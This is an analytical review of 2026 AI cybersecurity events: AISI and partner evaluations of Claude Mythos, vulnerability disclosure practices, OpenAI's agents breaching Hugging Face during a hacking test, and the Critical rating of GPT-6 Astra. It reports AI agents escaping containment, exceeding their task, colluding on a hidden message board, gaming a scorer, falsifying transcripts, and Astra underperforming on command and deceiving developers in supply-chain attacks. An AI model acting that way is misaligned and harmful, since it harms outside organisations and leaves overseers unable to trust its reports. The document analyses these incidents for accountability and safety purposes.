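The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of the model. In its evaluation, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when all such models were improving quickly. This supports Anthropic's account but is more restrained than Carlini and colleagues' phrase, "a watershed moment for security".

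AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long series of steps. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview ten times on each of two ranges. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones" in six of its ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three. The newer version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

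Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. By Wilson's method, six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from 31% to 83%, and three out of ten with 11% to 60%. But a single success shows that the model can complete the attack, and three are unlikely to be luck. The test does not show how often the model would succeed against a real company, where staff may notice an intrusion and respond. It also can't confirm the number of bugs Anthropic claimed, since attacking a network and searching source code are different tasks.

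Anthropic's May update cited the AISI result as a result for "Mythos Preview" without mentioning that AISI had tested a newer version. Readers could easily have thought it confirmed what Anthropic had said in April about the earlier version. A lab that cites an outside test should give the exact version tested.

The update also quoted several partners. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the false-alarm rate was better than that of human testers. These companies know their own code, and Mozilla counted flaws it had fixed. But Anthropic chose which partners to quote, and the companies may have searched harder than before because they had a new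 tool and free credits.

### From reports to patches

Open-source projects provide the best test of the claim over time, because outsiders can often see when a flaw is publicly fixed. Anthropic opened a dashboard in May to track its reports. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first figures with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest figures are from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

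| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have been patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

(The first row counts only Mythos Preview's findings in May, but all Claude models' findings in November.)

The rows are easy to confuse. Ottenheimer, who writes the flyingpenguin blog, objected that 23,019 was the model's own output and that people had checked only about 8% of it. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), which is good evidence that thousands of the bugs are real. But Anthropic hires the firms, and its definition of a true positive includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs the developers will probably never fix. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported,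 3,225 went to developers without the firms reviewing them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

By that measure the results are still modest. VulnCheck, a company that tracks public vulnerability records, found 40 in an early search that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that named Glasswing. In June Schneier returned to the subject in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He thought it odd that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected something "fishy about the data", and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

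Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: most reports were less than 90 days old, some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. The first now explains much less. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some may have been dropped from the count as duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, but the delay is too large for the recency of the reports to be its main cause.

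Overload is the more convincing explanation. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Companies that pay staff to fix their own code patch bugs faster. Anthropic says its customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Each bug in a large early announcement takes up somebody's time, which the headline doesn't show.

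The dashboard has also needed corrections. VulnCheck found cases in which a developer seemed to have released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one, Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings. It explained the change on the site, and its willingness to lower the totals makes them more believable.

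### The October total

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced a far larger number, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners had found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical. The company said the total came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

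The partners who answered the survey said they had found 129,000 bugs. Multiplying that count by five gives 645,000, but this figure is a guess because it assumes that the partners who did not answer were similar to those who did. Partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer, and those with the most code would find more bugs whatever tool they used.

The word "verified" also covers two different procedures. Outside firms reviewed reports of open-source flaws, and readers can look up how many they reviewed and how many they rejected. The partners judged the flaws in their own software, and readers have no public list, ledger or count of patches to check. The total may well be accurate, because the partners are best placed to know whether a bug in their software is real. Anthropic could make the total more useful by publishing how many partners answered, how each defined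 a verified flaw, and how many flaws they had fixed.

### The confidentiality terms

Glasswing partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements that limited what they could say about their findings outside the programme. This caused a problem when a flaw affected more than one organization. Suppose a bank with access to Mythos finds a weakness in payment software that dozens of other banks use. The vendor needs to know first, but if the bank can't warn the others, they lose the chance to reduce their exposure while they wait for a patch, for example by disconnecting the software from the internet.

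Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that the partners had asked for the agreements, and that it had since adapted them so that "key information can be shared broadly", as Tech Brew reported. Partners would have wanted them because a company that lets a powerful model search its products does not want another participant to announce what the model found. The terms suited organizations inside the programme better than those outside it, which had not agreed to them and could not know what information they were missing.

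Financial regulators had been privately pressing for a change, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. They argued that such findings should not stay within a programme that excluded most financial supervisors. Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England.

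The looser terms Anthropic introduced in May still require partners to leave time for patching and to withhold details that attackers could use. Quartz (2026) reported that findings were reaching community and regional banks that had no access to Mythos. Nobody has published an example of a warning that the original agreements stopped, so it is hard to say how much harm those agreements did. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by allowing private warnings to affected organizations from the start and restricting only public statements.

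### Deadlines for bugs that models find

The usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that a secret flaw will probably stay secret for a few months. The OpenSSL collision shows why that assumption is becoming less safe. If one model can find a flaw, another may find it soon afterwards, and the second model's user may be an attacker.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave this as a reason for shortening its deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares the new schedule with that of Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI took the opposite approach in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), published before the 2026 surge in bug reports.

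| Finder | Time before it publishes a flaw |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for reports made before 2027 | 90 days |
| Anthropic, for reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| OpenAI, policy of June 2025 | No fixed limit |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows up to 14 more days if a developer is making progress, and sets a target of seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the developer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

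OpenAI explained that complex bugs may need more time and closer collaboration, and it reserved the right to publish when the public interest requires it. An open-ended policy helps developers who are working on a fix, but it puts little pressure on those who aren't, and users may stay exposed without knowing it.

Short deadlines have the opposite weakness. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that under Project Zero's schedule, maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic's figures partly support him. With so many flaws still unpatched after five months, a strict 30-day limit could make many of them public while users have no defence. Anthropic says it will send a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible, but someone still has to check that a machine-written patch is safe.

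When Anthropic announced the new deadlines, it was already giving maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that had passed the longer limit of 90 days. That was probably the right choice for users of the unpatched software, but it makes the published deadline a poor guide to when the public will learn of a flaw. Anthropic therefore needs to report how often it grants extensions.

### Announcing that a report exists

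Project Zero has tried another way of telling people early. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would try publishing a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline. For example, the team's public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), includes a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

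The notice is mainly for companies that build the vendor's software into their own products. They can ask the vendor about the flaw and prepare to pass on the fix. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reported that Willis said the practice would not help attackers, because Project Zero holds back technical details and demonstration code until the deadline. Schneier wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the policy in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

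The public can learn from an early notice which product has a problem and when to expect the details, but the notice contains no proof. Publishing a hash allows proof later, though it is useless to customers in the meantime. Anthropic adds the status and severity ratings to its ledger once the developer has the report, but withholds the project's name until the disclosure window closes.

Naming the affected product is riskier now than it was in 2025, because an attacker with a capable model can search that product for the flaw. The risk is small for a company such as Apple, since attackers already study its products and it has staff to respond. But a notice about a project run by two volunteers could attract attackers before the project has a patch. Anthropic could publish early notices for large vendors, with a hash of each report, and keep listing only the hash for small projects.

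## The Hugging Face breach: OpenAI's first account and the later reports

Anthropic could choose when to announce Mythos. OpenAI had much less freedom in July 2026, when it learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm had already happened, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack four days earlier without knowing whose models had carried it out.

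The models were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, as part of OpenAI's internal testing. They ran as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities and meant to keep them inside an isolated test environment. They reached the internet anyway and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

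| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
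| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds two updates, and Hugging Face publishes a detailed post-mortem |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk on the incident at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face's first notice, which Willison (2026) quoted, attributed the attack to an AI agent but added "used LLM still not known". The company reported what it had found and stated the main fact it didn't know, so it had nothing to retract on that point when OpenAI supplied the information five days later.

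### Comparing the accounts

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", described its findings as preliminary and promised more. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted at OpenAI's request, examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

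| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | Reports of 26 August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | GPT-5.6 Sol and, for about 95% of the agents, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release | Revised on 28 July |
| Number of agents | Not stated | About 700 in the attack | Missing |
| Damage at Hugging Face | Models ran code on its servers and reached secret data | Models ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Held, but lacked figures |
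| Motive | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Revised |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face's help | Incomplete |
| Other victims | None mentioned | Among others, a customer of the cloud platform Modal and a user of an unnamed service | Missing, partly added on 28 July |
| Earlier warning signs | None mentioned | Staff saw signs in late May, June and early July | Missing |

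The main points of OpenAI's first account were correct. Its models had carried out the attack during a test with reduced safeguards, they had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and Hugging Face had detected and stopped them. OpenAI admitted this within about a day of finding the evidence, and it told Hugging Face before it told the public. It also dated its later updates and placed them above the original text, so readers can see what changed.

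The correction about the models mattered because "pre-release" had suggested that customers would soon get the more capable model. A week later, OpenAI said the model was an internal prototype that it had since deactivated.

### The number of agents

The July announcement referred to "the models" and sometimes "the model", without saying how many copies were running. About ten days later, *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) still referred to OpenAI's "test agent" in the singular. McKerchar works for the security company Sophos and was writing for other specialists.

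Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Willison considered the size of this group the biggest revelation in the outside report. Defenders need to know the group's size because hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries can try many approaches at once.

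Even an exact number can change when it is retold. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put "thousands" of agents on the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but most never used the board. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* instead gives about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days. A lab that publishes such figures should say whether it is counting agents launched, agents that communicated, agents that attacked, or individual actions.

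### The revised motive

In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the solutions to the test, and that all its evidence showed them "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning and concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

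OpenAI's August documents are not quite consistent about this. In the technical report, OpenAI still described the models as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that many agents kept attacking even though they had had the correct answer for days.

The revised motive is more worrying than the first because agents that want to fool a scorer have a reason to falsify the record of what they did. These agents researched ways to do that, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

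OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts. OpenAI's statement could still be true if its monitors read a different record, or if it had not observed the cases that the investigators found. Wijk and colleagues could not resolve the discrepancy because OpenAI did not show them its report before publication.

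### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's claim that it discovered the activity internally is true of the alert on 19 July. But that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server turned up in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

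The July announcement should have credited the discovery to both companies, since neither had enough evidence alone. It also left out how far the agents had got inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

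### What staff had already noticed

The most serious omission from the July account concerned the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes these events:

1. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
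3. On 5 July, after a shared software service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, and the company reported a flaw to its developer the next day.
4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

OpenAI mentioned none of this in its announcement or its two July updates. It may not have connected the events by 21 July, when it had known of its involvement for only a day. But it had opened a security incident on 5 July, so it could at least have said that it had found an earlier compromise in the same test environment and was checking for a link.

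The August explanation is also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, but responders had traced an alert to such a board eight days earlier. Either that finding did not reach the leaders or nobody recognized its importance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing what happened.

OpenAI also described its mistake in two ways on the same day, writing in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the summary that they "should have". The summary's wording is a stronger admission because it implies that a reasonable team would have acted, which "could" leaves open.

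### Questions from Congress

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he wrote that there was evidence OpenAI had known about the agents' "rogue behavior" and had let the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He called the decision "reckless" and sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

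MeriTalk noted that the outside investigators had not examined when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour, so their report cannot support Hawley's claim. OpenAI's own report supports a narrower claim, that some employees knew agents were breaking the rules inside OpenAI's systems and that the tests continued after a short break. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on, though Hawley's sentence could easily lead readers to think someone did.

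Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. In reply to both senators, a spokesman pointed to the investigation and report OpenAI had completed, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI.

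Representative Greg Casar cited OpenAI's admission about late May in a letter to Anthropic, which had found break-ins of its own when it reviewed past test runs. Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at the company had noticed unusual activity before that review, and whether it would publish a report "of comparable depth" to OpenAI's. The detailed report exposed OpenAI to criticism but also set a standard that others could apply to its rivals.

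### Two opposite complaints

On 23 July, two days after the announcement, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) described two opposite complaints. One was that the phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" exaggerated the event and advertised the model's power, and the other was that OpenAI had disclosed too little.

Readers who suspected that OpenAI's post was advertising could find support in the rest of it, which contained a lot of product information for a notice about breaking into another company. OpenAI wrote that its models had shown "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", mentioned one "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and included a chart of how well different models perform in simulated attacks. It also encouraged defenders to apply for special access to its models.

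Still, promotional wording doesn't show that OpenAI welcomed the incident, which harmed the company. By early September, OpenAI had received a subpoena and was facing a Senate investigation over the incident, and it had delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

OpenAI also claimed more than it could know when it called the incident "unprecedented". Anthropic later found that one of its models had broken into a real organization in April. In a statement at the end of the same post, Hugging Face's chief executive more carefully called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". By August OpenAI had narrowed its claim to the "first known case" of a group of agents attacking without authorization, and it should have included the word "known" from the start.

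The complaint about missing detail was the stronger of the two. The original post didn't say when the attack happened or how many agents or servers were involved. A week later, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its announcement, and reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for more detail.

Some of the August criticism was similar. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report contained neither code nor the agents' prompt, while Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap. They reported that the instructions told each agent to use one specific vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail the test, but the agents worked around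 these instructions.

Both complaints had merit. OpenAI's announcement put too much emphasis on its models' capabilities and was too vague about what the models had done.

### Rogue model or containment failure

Much of the press reported that the models had escaped their makers' control. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "rogue". Altman called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". A headline about GPT-2 had likewise attributed a stronger phrase to OpenAI than the one in its post.

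McKerchar called the breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argued that familiar security measures stop attacks by people and AI agents alike, and that anyone running an autonomous agent should assume it can reach the whole internet until they have proved otherwise. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that other critics agreed that such incidents result from security lapses at AI companies.

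The framing of the breach changes who has to answer for it. If a model went rogue, OpenAI appears to be a surprised bystander. If the breach shows a new kind of attacker, the main duty falls on security teams everywhere to improve their defences. But if OpenAI failed to contain its own test, it is responsible in the same way as a laboratory that lets a dangerous sample escape. The title of OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, omits the fact that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

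IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) places the fault more precisely, with the people and procedures that missed the warning signs. The events of June and early July support this view. A better test environment might have stopped the agents, but so might ending the test on 27 June.

Containment explains only part of the breach. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, and they often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused. Axios reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In its August report, OpenAI accepted that its training had rewarded some agents for breaking out of the limits of their tasks. According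 to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model's goals and behaviour) as of security.

This makes the models' behaviour part of the explanation, but OpenAI is no less responsible, because it trained the models and ran the test. "Rogue" is a poor description because it suggests that the behaviour had no cause.

OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI could have prevented the breach with methods it already understood, which supports the containment view. But OpenAI tuned its monitoring for the investigation, when it already knew about this incident. Detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch future incidents.

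### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. They supplied the number of agents, the revised motive and the evidence of falsified transcripts.

The investigators also got OpenAI to hand over better data. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in drafts that these were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of them duplicates. The investigators tested this larger set, a kind of check that readers of the espionage report never got. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity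 in the week of the attack.

But they depended on OpenAI for almost everything:

- OpenAI supplied the messages and transcripts, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.
- They could not run the research model that led the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.
- OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The May observations, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response were outside the agreed scope.
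- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, where their private version had over 100.

Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model. The investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used that model. Those details are directly relevant to why the agents behaved as they did, a question the investigators had not agreed to study.

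Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they checked samples of its work. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues reported that the model made errors in its reading and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admitted that they chose some of their wording partly out of concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, though they stood by their conclusions.

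Few outside reviewers are this open about their limits, which makes the findings more trustworthy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in late July, just before this investigation began, METR argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and be able to run the models and examine training data. In this case, access to internal incident records and to the staff who handled the alerts would matter just as much, because the August reports give an independent account of what the agents did in July but rely on OpenAI alone for what its employees knew in May and June.

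## GPT-6 Astra: saying that a danger cannot be ruled out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The announcement came seventeen days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a breach in which Astra played no part. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that early tests could not exclude these abilities, but does not claim that Astra had them. The company wrote that it was tightening its security in response to the test results.

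A precautionary rating rests on the same reasoning, which makes sense when one mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose that safeguards work, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would do 50 times as much harm as adding them. The safeguards are then worth adding if there is more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. Readers can therefore infer little from the rating about how likely the danger is, because a lab could reasonably give it whether the probability is 3% or 90%.

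### Four statements that are easy to confuse

After testing a model for a dangerous ability, a lab can make four statements that sound alike. OpenAI has made all four about Astra, mostly in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Statement | Evidence it needs | OpenAI's example | How it gets distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We found the ability" | Success on realistic targets under stated conditions | Critical hacking ability, from September | Retellings drop the conditions |
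| "We could not exclude it" | Tests that leave both answers open | Critical hacking ability, on 7 August | Retellings turn it into a finding |
| "We treat the model as if it had it" | The same open result, and a decision to apply safeguards | High biological ability | The rating looks like a measurement |
| "We excluded it" | Failure on enough tests, after a serious attempt to draw out the ability | Critical biological ability | "Not on these tests" becomes "safe" |

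Suppose a lab decides that a model is dangerous if it can break into at least 20% of well-defended systems. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, as in AISI's tests of Mythos. If six succeeded, the whole 95% confidence interval would be above 20%, and the lab could conclude that the model is dangerous. Three successes would leave the question open. Even zero successes would not settle it, because the true rate could still be as high as 28%. To rule out the danger, the lab would need about 20 failures in a row, which would lower the upper limit to 16%.

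Low scores can rule out a danger only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what Astra can do. It also found that Astra could often underperform without being noticed when told to do so, which weakens any claim that low scores rule out a danger.

An early distortion appeared in *OpenAI Designates Upcoming Astra Model as 'Critical' for Cybersecurity*, a summary that was online by 7 August. It stated that OpenAI had already "classified" Astra as critical, which OpenAI did not do until September.

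OpenAI's own system card also blurs the difference between demonstrating a danger and being unable to rule it out. Its overview of the test results states that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The detailed section says only that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". Astra passed the warning mark on three of four tests, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised its score from 63% to 90%, against a mark of 80%. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model, but someone who reads only the overview will think that the tests demonstrated the ability.

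### How the wording developed

Anthropic made the first prominent statement of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step provisional. It had not determined that Opus 4 was capable enough to require ASL-3, but it could not rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. In the same announcement, it did rule out that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, needed ASL-3 and that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level, so readers could see that its tests could support either conclusion.

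In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks online, as having reached the High level in biology, even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out.

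OpenAI had already written in late 2025 that it was planning "as though each new model" could reach High in hacking. It defined High as developing working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This is prudent planning, but readers learn less about any one model from a label that a lab expects to apply to every new model.

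A precautionary rating can also last a long time. OpenAI's biology rating was still precautionary for Astra, 14 months after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says further laboratory trials with people might change the rating, but such trials are slow and, as the 2025 trial with novices showed, may not settle the question. Hacking is easier to test, because an attack on a copy of a program either works or fails within hours or days. OpenAI was at first unsure about Astra's hacking ability but reached a finding 25 days later.

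### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's framework sets two conditions for Critical hacking ability, and a model needs to meet only one:

1. It can find flaws of all severity levels that developers do not know about, and write working attacks on them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

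("Hardened" means that the system has extra defences against attack.)

OpenAI published this definition on 7 August but gave no test names, scores or date for an update. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met it, and gave some of the results. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September, when it began releasing the model.

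OpenAI's rules do not forbid releasing a model with a Critical rating, and the company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking work, with approved defenders to follow. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The rating describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and most customers do not get that access.

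### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is its most impressive result but also its least informative. In this test, a model must turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into an attack. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the test does not measure whether it can find unknown flaws. OpenAI also warned that Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one.

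OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The evidence closest to meeting the definition came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the developers and withheld the products'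 names.

Irregular, an outside company, also tested the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures do not rule out the ability to attack hardened targets, since by Wilson's method they are consistent with a success rate of up to 35%. But they are some evidence against a rating that depends on that ability, and OpenAI did not explain how it reconciled them with its own tests.

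The published evidence shows that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least two hardened products with almost no human help. OpenAI's definition requires "many" such products but gives no number, and the company did not say which of the two conditions it considered met. OpenAI may well be right that two products and a set of benchmarks were enough, but that is a judgement, so "we now believe" was a fair way to word it.

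### AISI's results of 28 September

AISI instead studied whether Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, where other language models imitated the responses of the outside world. AISI tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, one that plants malicious code in software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this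 as approval.

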